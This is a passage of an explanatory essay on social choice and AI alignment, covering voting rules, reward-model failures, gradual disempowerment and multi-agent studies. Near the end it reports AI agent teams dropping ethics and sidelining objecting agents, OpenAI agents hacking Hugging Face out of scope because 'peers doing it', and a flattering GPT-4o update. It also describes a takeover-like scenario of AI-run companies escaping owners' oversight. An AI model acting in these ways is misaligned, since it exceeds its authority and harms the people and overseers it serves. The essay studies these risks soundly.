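Answer C in this example could be a slightly worse copy of B, such as the same advice with a clumsy last sentence. All 100 judges rank C just below B. If the language model also writes C, the winner changes from A to B, even though no judge has changed their mind about A or B.

Near-identical candidates would be an odd accident in an election, but language models constantly write the same answer in slightly different words. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that protection against such copies may therefore matter more for chatbots than for choosing a restaurant. They note that the Borda rule gives very little protection.

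Copies can also help A. Suppose C is a distinct answer, but the model has written A in 20 wordings, and judges who compare two of these wordings pick one at random. Each wording of A now has a Borda score of 0.50 and B has 0.48, so A wins. B's big win over C now counts for one twenty-second of B's average instead of a third.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and co-authors, which weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. The 20 wordings of A sit close together, so they share roughly the weight a single answer would have. If the regions around A, B and C are equally large, the scores go back to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.32.

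Procaccia and co-authors proved that, with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes any score. But the proof assumes that as two answers become more alike, judges become evenly split between them. The clumsy copy of B violates this assumption if every judge notices the last sentence. B then beats A by 0.60 to 0.53, even if A has half of the total weight and B and C have a quarter each.

The remedy also needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and somebody has to choose it. "Take both pills" and "Don't take both pills" differ by only one word but give opposite advice.

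### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If every judge prefers B to C, B gets the higher score. Real reward models can't guarantee even this. They have to score answers that no judge has seen, so they compute scores from features of the text and can't set each answer's score independently.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that if a reward model's score is just a weight multiplied by one feature, the model can rank three answers that differ in that feature in only two of the six possible ways. If the feature is length, for instance, the model can put the longest answer first or the shortest first, but never the middle one.

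In 2024, Ge and co-authors proved that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank two answers the opposite way from every single judge. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry formula and with a broad family of other ways to fit the scores. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one judge. To make it concrete, suppose the two features are detail and courtesy, and the judge gives half as much weight to detail as to courtesy:

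| | Detail | Courtesy | Judge's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detailed answer** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Brief answer** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Polite answer** | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The judge likes the detailed answer best and slightly prefers the polite answer to the brief one. The reward model also has a weight for each feature, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1, which limits how large they can be. Weights in the same proportions as the judge's would get all three comparisons right. But the fit also improves when the preferred answer wins by more, and the detailed answer differs from the other two about 100 times as much as they differ from each other. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail and almost none on courtesy. As a result, the reward model ranks the polite answer below the brief one, because the polite answer is very slightly less detailed.

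Someone has to impose the limit on the weights when there is a single judge, but disagreement among many judges limits them automatically, because a large gap in scores between two disputed answers fits one side's choices very badly.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. For scores that are weighted sums, unanimity does hold if the training comparisons are spread evenly over all combinations of features and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Developers might be able to approximate these conditions by choosing comparisons carefully, but even when they hold, the scores can go against a majority.

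These proofs show only that such failures are possible. The main examples keep the features fixed, while many reward models also learn which features to use. 100 judges who disagree about most things will also seldom all agree about a pair of answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more if the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where an AI compares answers using such principles. An answer could then score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Nasipuri and colleagues found a way of fitting weights that, on one set of real judgements, reversed about 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry method. Because this figure combines the two kinds of preference, it doesn't measure how often the scores overruled everyone.

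### What comparisons don't reveal

Even a reward model that matched every vote would not capture how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 judges prefer answer X by 3 units of utility, and 40 prefer answer Y by 10. If the units mean the same for everyone, Y is better in total, by 400 to 180. If the 40 preferred Y by only 4 units, X would be better, by 180 to 160. But if judges always pick their favorite, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons in both cases.

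Inconsistent judges reveal slightly more about how strongly they care. Suppose each judge chooses between X and Y with the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives for her utilities, so people with weaker preferences pick their less favored answer more often. X then wins 57.2 percent of the time if the 40 care by 10 units and 57.9 percent if they care by 4. A developer would need very many comparisons to notice this difference, and a small change in how much the 60 care could cancel it. Halpern and colleagues note that populations with different total utilities can produce exactly the same win rates, so no method can reliably find the best answer from win rates alone.

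A method might still get fairly close. Its *distortion* is the ratio between the highest total utility that any choice of answers could achieve and the total that the method delivers, in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated distortion for judges whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Their formulas use a number η for how consistently judges choose. A judge who values one answer 0.25 more than another picks it 78 percent of the time if η is 5, and 99 percent of the time if η is 20. Halpern and colleagues report these results, which are approximations for large η:

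| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| **RLHF with no penalty for drifting** | at least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |
| **Any method that sees one comparison per judge** | at least about η/2 |
| **Nash learning from human feedback** | at most about η/2 |

If η is 20, RLHF could therefore deliver only a twentieth of the best possible total, or even less, and Nash learning about a tenth. These guarantees get worse as judges become more consistent, because consistent judges pick their favorite however slightly they prefer it, so their choices reveal less about how much they care. Like the price of anarchy, these figures describe worst cases and don't predict how a typical chatbot will do.

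One remedy is to ask more questions. If X and Y each win half of all comparisons, the judges may all be indifferent or they may be bitterly divided, and one answer per judge can't distinguish the two. Asking each judge twice could, because an indifferent judge will often give two different answers, while someone with a strong preference will nearly always repeat herself. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to work out how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population. The time a judge takes to decide may also carry some information about how much she cares.

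### Dropping the score

Nash learning from human feedback, the method in the last row of the table, treats training as a game between two models instead of giving answers scores. Both models answer the same question, and the one whose answer judges prefer wins. The aim is a model that no other model could beat more than half the time. For a single question with a fixed list of answers, such a model picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that judges would not prefer the answers from any other way of picking more than half the time on average. Social choice theorists call this a *maximal lottery*.

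When majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them, as Nasipuri and colleagues note, citing Liu and co-authors. A maximal lottery doesn't have to break the cycle. In the example of the three families, it would give each pasture rule a one in three chance. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the example with 100 judges, it would therefore choose A whether or not C was on the list.

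Nash learning is therefore the best possible method as measured by worst-case distortion, but it can still choose badly. If 60 judges mildly prefer X and 40 strongly prefer Y, it will always give everyone X. Exact copies of an answer can't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, no matter how close they are. When the lottery mixes answers, two people who ask the same question may get different ones by chance, which seems harmless for poems but much less so for medical advice.

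### Who gains and who loses

Distortion measures totals, so it doesn't show how RLHF affects each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, each person does exactly as well on average under RLHF as if each question went to a randomly drawn judge who picked the answer she preferred.

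If a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, judges see the same kinds of questions as later users, and the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its scores imply, then the model that best fits the judges' choices will deliver, on average, the same amount of each feature as those choices would. For example, its answers will be as courteous, on average, as the ones the judges would choose. Since only the features affect utility, each person's average utility will also be the same as under the judges' choices.

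This is like drawing one ballot from a hat, and if judges always pick their favorite, none can gain by lying here either. In the example with X and Y, the model would give X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent. If everyone's less favored answer is worth nothing to them, the average total is 268, more than the 180 from Nash learning and less than the 400 from always giving Y. But in the worst case, when a few people care enormously about something and most slightly prefer the opposite, the loss has no limit. The result no longer holds if the developer trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often than the scores imply.

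Wojtowicz and colleagues also used real choices from four settings: allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident), and comparing chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her choices, then calculated how well she would do under different methods compared with picking between the two answers at random.

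For the chatbot answers, RLHF, the random judge and a model that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities each left some people worse off than random picking would have. Setting a floor below which no person's utility may fall could prevent this, but it lowered average utility, and a stricter floor lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with those of many others.

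The worst case for the random judge didn't arise in any of the four settings. People mostly agreed about which kidney and food allocations were better and differed in how much they cared, though in the other two settings they often wanted opposite things. These results depend on estimated preferences, and the estimates for the chatbot data used only 15 features. Nobody asked the 2,387 people whether they liked the answers that each method would have given them.

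### Groups that no single model can satisfy

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of utility does little to help people who consider some answers unacceptable. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define a model as universally aligned if every answer it might give is morally acceptable to every group. They argue that when groups have conflicting moral views, no single model can meet this standard without refusing to answer.

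The formal assumption is too weak for this conclusion, because it requires only that two groups disagree about some answer. Suppose one group accepts both a blunt answer and a tactful one, and another accepts only the tactful one. They disagree about the blunt answer, but a model that always gives the tactful one satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if some question has no answer that every group accepts. Such questions surely exist, but the argument doesn't show how common they are.

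Habib and colleagues also argue that combining views can produce a model that fails every group. Suppose each group finds its own favorite answer 100 percent acceptable and every other group's favorite 20 percent acceptable, and is satisfied if the model's answers average at least 50 percent. If the model gives each favorite equally often, the average is 60 percent for each of two groups, so both are satisfied. With three groups, the average falls to about 47 percent and no group is satisfied.

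This is a good warning against always compromising, but the model doesn't have to do that. If it always gave one group's favorite, it would satisfy that group, and total acceptability would be the same as with the even mix. The even mix seems fairer to the other two groups, though by this standard it doesn't benefit them.

### Impossible, or just not neutral

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that RLHF cannot align an AI with everyone's values. Mishra uses Arrow's theorem to show that no voting rule for combining judgements meets every reasonable democratic condition, and Sen's theorem to show that a model can't respect the private preferences of more than one person.

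Both theorems are correct, but each shows a conflict only for some possible sets of preferences. The people who use a chatbot may not have those preferences.

The example in Mishra in fact contains no conflict between liberty and unanimity. Two judges choose whether a model should call a political party fascist, say it isn't, or stay neutral. One ranks the options neutral, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. Respecting each judge's liberty, as Mishra assigns it, leads to "not fascist", and there is no option that both judges prefer to that. There would be a conflict if the second judge ranked the options fascist, not fascist, neutral, as in Sen's story about Prude and Lewd.

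A chatbot can also answer different people differently. If one student doesn't want to see certain language and another doesn't mind it, the chatbot can respect both preferences, as long as neither student cares what the other reads.

Conitzer and colleagues take Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose a rule carefully. They think the usual lesson is to weaken the independence condition, which leaves many workable rules. They illustrate the choice with 23 voters and three options, which we can call D, E and F. Four voters rank them D, E, F, four rank them D, F, E, nine rank them E, F, D, four rank them F, D, E, and two rank them F, E, D. The majority preferences form a cycle, and the rules disagree:

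| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Borda** | Counts how many options each voter ranks below this one | F |
| **Instant runoff** | Repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places | D |
| **Ranked pairs** | Here, ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | E |
| **Maximal lottery** | Picks at random, so that no other lottery is preferred on average | E 64%, D 27%, F 9% |

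All four rules are usable and treat the voters equally. But they give different answers, so choosing a rule is partly choosing which answer wins. This supports Mishra's more modest proposal that developers should publish the voting rule they use. They may be using the Borda rule, or the rule that counts majority wins, without having thought of it as a voting rule.

Conitzer and colleagues want to make the choice explicit. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same set of answers, a rule chosen in advance combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. This would presumably cost more, since it takes several people to do what one judge does now. Another proposal is to predict how a representative sample of the population would rate each possible answer and have the model give the answer that wins a simulated vote.

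Explicit rules also make it easier to deal with strategic judges. A judge who dislikes an answer can lower its average rating by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median instead, exaggerating doesn't help her, just as asking for twenty cows didn't help the Kellers.

No rule for combining judgements can make up for asking the wrong people. Mishra reports that about half of the judges OpenAI had used were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and suggests low labor costs as the likely reason. A fair vote among these judges could still produce a chatbot that suits its users badly.

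Mishra's claim holds if a single model must give every person an answer they accept on every question. Most laws and school menus also fail this very strict standard. By a more ordinary standard, Conitzer and colleagues seem right that some methods are clearly better than others and that developers can choose among them. They also consider giving groups with very different values separate AI systems, as friends might split up between two restaurants. But they warn that, unlike the restaurants, these systems may have to deal with one another and could come into conflict.

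## Whether AI assistants that serve each person also serve people together

Developers could give each person an assistant that does what that person wants, instead of training one chatbot on everyone's pooled judgements. Nobody would then have to choose between the Borda rule and a maximal lottery, and each person would get blunt or gentle answers, whichever they prefer. This works well when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but many requests also affect other people. Suppose all 4,000 drivers in Braess's example had a perfect navigation assistant. Each assistant would correctly recommend the route over the new link, which is fastest whatever the other drivers do, and everyone's trip would take 80 minutes instead of the 65 it would take without the link.

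In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe this as the difference between direct and social alignment. An AI system is *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organization that runs it. It is *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The navigation assistants are directly aligned but not socially aligned.

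In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out the applicants' race to make it fair. The program picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in the data he trained it on. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted didn't get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. He learns that it greatly increases political polarization, but leaves it running. Mark got what he wanted, but he imposed an externality on everyone who has to live with the polarization, including people who never use the network.

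Ted needs better engineering, but Mark's system already works as he intended. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to social norms, laws, markets and technical design to change what Mark does.

Social alignment also requires someone to weigh some people's wants against others', which separate assistants were supposed to avoid. For example, someone has to decide whether the polarization outweighs the users' enjoyment. Korinek and Balwit think the ideal, a welfare function that ranks every outcome, is unattainable. They propose a partial ranking, which compares some outcomes and leaves others unranked. A partial ranking is enough to judge the drivers' case, because they all prefer 65 minutes to 80, but it may not be enough to judge Mark's network.

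### What people would ask for

One prediction is that such assistants would mostly increase their owners' consumption. An AI that does what its owner wants makes the owner richer, and people spend most of their wealth on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3 percent of a typical American household's spending. A company that offered an AI that works for all of humanity would probably find few buyers, just as employers seldom hire someone who plans to spend the day helping strangers.

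This need not be bad for people. If everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves, they may all live well. Those who predict this worry more about beings that have no assistant of their own. Many people dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, their owners might accept that suffering too.

One reply is that people may eventually have everything they want for themselves, and then even a weak concern for others could direct most of their spending. But people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Another reply is that error is more dangerous than selfishness, because well-meaning people could be wrong about what is good or waste their new wealth on wars and arms races.

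People might also want help resisting their own impulses. Someone might buy an AI that tricks her into exercising, and a whole society might build one that limits its members' selfishness for the sake of their grandchildren. The second is harder to imagine as a product because many people would have to agree on the limits. Still, people already accept some limits of this kind, since many who give little to charity vote for taxes that help strangers.

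### Companies that drift away from their owners

AI researchers have argued at length about scenarios in which many AI systems together cause harm although no single one is to blame. In a typical version, companies hand over their management to AI systems one after another. At first, each board of directors meets regularly with its AI chief executive and corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. Every board wants all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it, and antitrust law may forbid them to try. The companies increasingly trade with one another, and less and less of what they make benefits people. In the worst version, they eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

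Each AI in this story follows its board's instructions, including the instruction to stop asking for approval. Each board makes a sensible choice given what the others are doing, much as the prisoners do when they confess.

Critics answer that these AIs are already failing their own users. Shareholders want to stay alive, so an AI executive that served them would warn them that the company was heading for disaster, and would work at least as hard to secure food and water as to build factories. Competition may force a company to invest efficiently, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. On this view, a system that satisfies its board at each meeting while drifting away from what the board really wants has clearly failed at direct alignment.

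Defenders of the scenario reply that alignment is a matter of degree and that small losses add up. If a company keeps 99.99 percent of its responsiveness to its owners with each decision, it will have only 37 percent left after 10,000 decisions. (The calculation assumes that nobody notices the drift and corrects it, which is exactly what the critics expect a good AI to help with.)

Raising a company's share price can also fail to serve its shareholders, though the two are easy to confuse. The company can raise the price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, by locking her in as a customer, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she also owns. An AI that maximized the price could therefore do exactly what the company's managers asked and still leave her worse off.

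The critics also argue that a few governments hold enough economic and military power to rein in companies. If AI advisers honestly told these governments' leaders that everyone was about to die, the leaders would have as strong a motive to act as they have to avoid nuclear war. Defenders answer that leaders may rely on AI systems that are worse at bargaining than they seem. Two countries' systems might each threaten automatic retaliation because they sincerely believe it would keep the peace. The critics doubt that leaders would hand over such decisions completely, and they expect that an AI powerful enough to run a war could forecast this danger.

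The critics seem right about the most extreme version, since it is hard to see why AIs that served their users would let them suffocate without warning. Their argument is weaker for milder harms. A navigation assistant could tell every driver that the link makes everyone slower, and each driver would still take it. A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act together. A few governments might manage this, but thousands of companies would find it much harder.

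### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, shop and strike, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to paying for labor. A person can buy coffee mainly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

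The process they describe has several steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more jobs, and companies that keep human workers lose out to companies that don't.
2. Wages make up a shrinking share of the economy. People have relatively less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits. They depend less on citizens as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to educate them or listen to them.
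4. The companies that gain use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an idea that badly harmed the people who believed it tended to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems can spread ideas by themselves, such an idea can survive without healthy believers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today because they own shares or receive government payments, but they control less and less of what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to pay for necessities. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

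The account depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, because people who still do something valuable keep some bargaining power. It also assumes that people's political influence depends heavily on their economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet they are a powerful group in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a government with no need for its citizens might stop taking elections seriously. No rich economy has run with so little human labor, so there is little direct evidence on either side.

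The critics' question about shareholders also applies here. If every AI served its owner, it is unclear why it would compete with her for land she needs. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems effectively own themselves. A simpler danger is that some people will own very little. A perfectly loyal assistant can't do much for people who have no savings and whose work nobody wants to buy. They would be in Ada's position when she had only three figs to trade.

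### When an action becomes almost free

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes a problem that could arise much sooner, while AI still helps people work instead of replacing them. Commenting on a proposed regulation, appealing a decision or requesting public records takes effort, which keeps the number of submissions low enough for officials to read. AI removes most of that effort. Even if each submission is polite, reasonable and exactly what the user wanted to say, the total can be more than the agency can handle.

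For example, suppose 900 people want to influence a regulation, and the agency's staff have time to read 600 comments, which they pick at random. The table shows the chance that they read at least one comment from a particular woman:

| | Everyone else sends one | Everyone else sends ten |
|---|---|---|
| **She sends one** | 67% | 7% |
| **She sends ten** | Almost 100% | 50% |

If writing takes no effort, she is better off sending ten, no matter what the others do. Everyone therefore sends ten, and each person's chance of being heard falls from 67 to 50 percent, because the staff now spend about a quarter of their time on people they have already heard from.

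A limit of one comment per person would solve this, but the agency would have to check who people are without invading their privacy. It could also filter out AI-written text, but detection works less well once someone has paraphrased or lightly edited it, and a strict filter rejects comments from real citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some agencies to respond with complicated forms or paid fast lanes, which would shut out people with little time or money.

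The cited evidence supports the mechanism better than the claim that it is already doing serious damage. The clearest example of a flooded office didn't depend on AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. Other research shows that language models can produce enough submissions to overwhelm a public comment system, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

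They are also concerned that many people may rely on the same few models. Condorcet's result about majorities holds only if voters make their mistakes independently. If 101 voters all follow one assistant that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

Assistants could also drive people's opinions apart by telling each user what she already believes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too flattering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict whether opinions will converge or harden into separate camps.

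### Experiments on groups of AI agents

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment generally doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups, so developers have to establish it again at each level. The drivers are enough to show that it need not carry over. Two recent experiments with real AI models found that a group can act quite differently from its members.

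In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested how easily language models follow a majority. They ran groups of 50 copies of the same model, each holding one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, they picked one copy at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies had no memory of earlier steps. The team used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

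One formula fitted nearly all the results. The probability that a copy chooses the opinion the model favors by default is

½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1).

Here m is the share of the group that holds the default opinion minus the share that holds the other, h is the strength of the model's own bias, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

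Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly split group, a copy picks its default opinion 69 percent of the time. But if 94 percent of the group holds the other opinion, a copy picks the default only about 6 percent of the time. Those choices keep the group at 94 percent for a long time, even though every member is biased toward the default. If h is 0.4, a copy facing the same majority picks the default about 13 percent of the time, so the minority grows and eventually the whole group returns to the default.

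Both patterns appeared in the experiment. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90 percent started with "biological sex classification," nearly every group stayed with it. But on energy, Gemma groups always returned to renewables, and copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always returned to their default even on gender. According to the formula, groups of Gemma copies could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for the Gemini model the team tested and about 30 percent for the ChatGPT model.

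Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect. When the team added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma copies, the group switched its opinion on gender and didn't switch back after those agents were removed. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of its default opinion, which is a much weaker sense of the word than harming people or disobeying a user. Some of the pairs of opinions were trivial, such as cats or dogs. The copies also had no arguments to consider and no user to serve, so they lost nothing by agreeing with the majority. The experiment is good evidence that groups of models can get stuck in a position, but it doesn't show that they would abandon a user's interests as easily.

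*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents built from the same model, on 12 tasks where the most profitable answer was often unethical. In ten of the tasks, a consulting firm had to advise a client, in situations based on enforcement actions by American federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, when false stories tended to get more. The other had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

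An AI grader scored the consultants' proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. The table shows how much the team's average score differed from the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
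|---|---|---|---|
| **Consulting** | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| **News recommendations** | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In consulting, single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

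The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to produce financial projections rarely thought about whether the whole plan was wrong. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails. In one software run, an agent that had itself written a more balanced program approved a colleague's plan that promoted misinformation.

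The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings but left it unchanged for news recommendations. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no such gap, in one case because single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. Anthropic employs most of the researchers, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. (An earlier title had "are" where the current one has "can be".)

Großmann points out that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The agents in each group also shared a task or had no stake in the outcome, so neither experiment tests what happens when many assistants serve people with competing wants. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

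An incident in 2026 suggests that conformity among agents can matter outside experiments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognized the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is only one agent's stated reason. METR, which evaluates AI models, also classed the hack as misalignment, so it isn't a case of well-aligned agents going wrong as a group.

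### Assistants that bargain

Groups of assistants could also do better than the people they serve. They could find one another and negotiate in seconds, avoiding many of the transaction costs that Coase thought often prevent people from bargaining.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two people whose assistants try to book the same hotel room for the same night. The assistants know what else their users want. One of them can give up the room for a payment and spend it later on something its user cares about more. Say the room is worth $30 more to the first user than her next choice, and $80 more to the second user than his. If the first gives it up for $50, she gains $20 and he gains $30. This arrangement also uses the scattered knowledge that Hayek wrote about, because no central planner has to know why either of them likes the hotel.

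The 4,000 drivers could gain even more if their assistants agreed each night whose turn it was to use the link the next morning. That many people could not realistically use telephones to arrange a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but their assistants might be able to.

Even when negotiating takes little effort, one driver could refuse to sign unless the others paid her. A driver would also gain by breaking the deal on any morning when nobody was checking, and an assistant that did only what she wanted would help her. The deal is much safer if the assistants can commit to refusing when their own users ask them to cheat. A driver might therefore be better off with an assistant that doesn't always obey her, provided everyone else has one too.

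Tomašev and colleagues are fairly cautious themselves, citing early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so people with better AI could gain at the expense of others. Payments also favor whoever has more money. Giving every user the same amount of a special currency would help, if people couldn't buy more of it. Automated bargaining can also go wrong faster than people can react. Trading programs are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. Tomašev and colleagues would like some separation between the markets where AI agents trade and the rest of the economy, but no single company or user can create it, so this is itself a collective action problem.

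Institutions may also adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. According to Großmann, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. An agency with too many comments can change its rules, and a company whose AI consultants ignore ethical objections can appoint someone to hear those objections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may give institutions years to adjust, while earlier technologies gave them decades. Großmann accepts that institutions shape what AI does, but adds that their adjustments can create new risks. For example, an agency might respond to a flood of comments by introducing a paid fast lane, which would not help everyone.

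### What evidence would decide the question

The most useful experiment would give assistants to people whose wants conflict. Researchers could assign some groups assistants that serve only their own users, and other groups assistants that can also make binding deals with one another. They would measure how well everybody does, including people without an assistant. Commuting would be a good first test because travel times are easy to measure and nearly all drivers want the same thing. If the bargaining assistants cut travel times for almost everyone, and kept doing so after drivers had learned to cheat, that would be strong evidence for the optimists.

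Researchers could also ask users the two questions that revealed the social media trap, one about giving up their own assistant and one about everyone giving theirs up. A job applicant might badly want an AI that sends out 200 applications for her but still prefer a world in which nobody had one.

The figures to collect from institutions flooded with submissions are the number of submissions, how long each takes to process, and how many different people get a hearing. Comparing offices that limit submissions per person with similar offices that don't would help separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as an angrier public.

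Gradual disempowerment is harder to test before it happens. A fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be an early sign, but it would support only the first half of the argument. The second half is that governments which depend less on their citizens' work and taxes will serve them less well. If workers' share fell a long way in several democracies but their citizens kept the same control over taxes, public services and elections, Kulveit and colleagues would probably be wrong about how much human influence depends on human work.

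## Whether preferences are the right thing to aim at

Suppose AI assistants bargained so well that the 4,000 drivers never got in one another's way and every user got what she asked for. Whether this made the world better would still depend on what people asked for. On one view of welfare, getting what you want is good for you in itself, whatever you want. That is easy to accept when you want a cup of coffee, but much harder to accept for some other wants.

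### Awkward wants

Some wants rest on false beliefs, as when the fan stayed for the encore because she wrongly thought she could still catch her train. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, mentions misinformed preferences as one reason scholars doubt that preferences are a reliable guide to wellbeing.

Defenders of the view can answer that many such wants are only means to something else. A woman who asks her doctor for antibiotics to cure a cold wants to get well sooner. Antibiotics don't cure colds, so getting them leaves the want that mattered unsatisfied. This answer works for most mistakes about means, but less well for wants that a person would lose on learning the truth. Suppose a man loves singing in a choir partly because he believes he has a fine voice. He doesn't, and he would quit if he heard a recording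 of himself. It would be odd to conclude that singing in the choir does him no good.

Wants can also adapt to bad circumstances. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. By his own preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of a good society if people's wants have adjusted to what the society lets them have.

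Take a girl in a village whose school admits only boys. If she grows up seeing no point in reading, an aid agency that counts satisfied wants will find nothing to fix. If she still hopes to read, the agency can improve its count either by getting her into the school or by talking her out of hoping, and the second is cheaper. (Not every modest want is like this, since some people try grapes and dislike them. One test is whether the want returns when the option does, but nobody can run that test until the school admits girls.)

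In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried about "external preferences", or preferences about what other people should get. In an example adapted from his, a town can build a swimming pool or a theater. Forty people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 would use neither but favor the pool because they admire athletes. If every preference counts, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wants and once because other people think well of them. The problem is worse when the 20 vote against a group because they despise it.

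Ignoring external preferences, however, can lead to a plan that everyone involved likes less, as with Prude and Lewd. For instance, a charity might split a holiday evenly between a grandfather and a granddaughter who would both rather she had all of it.

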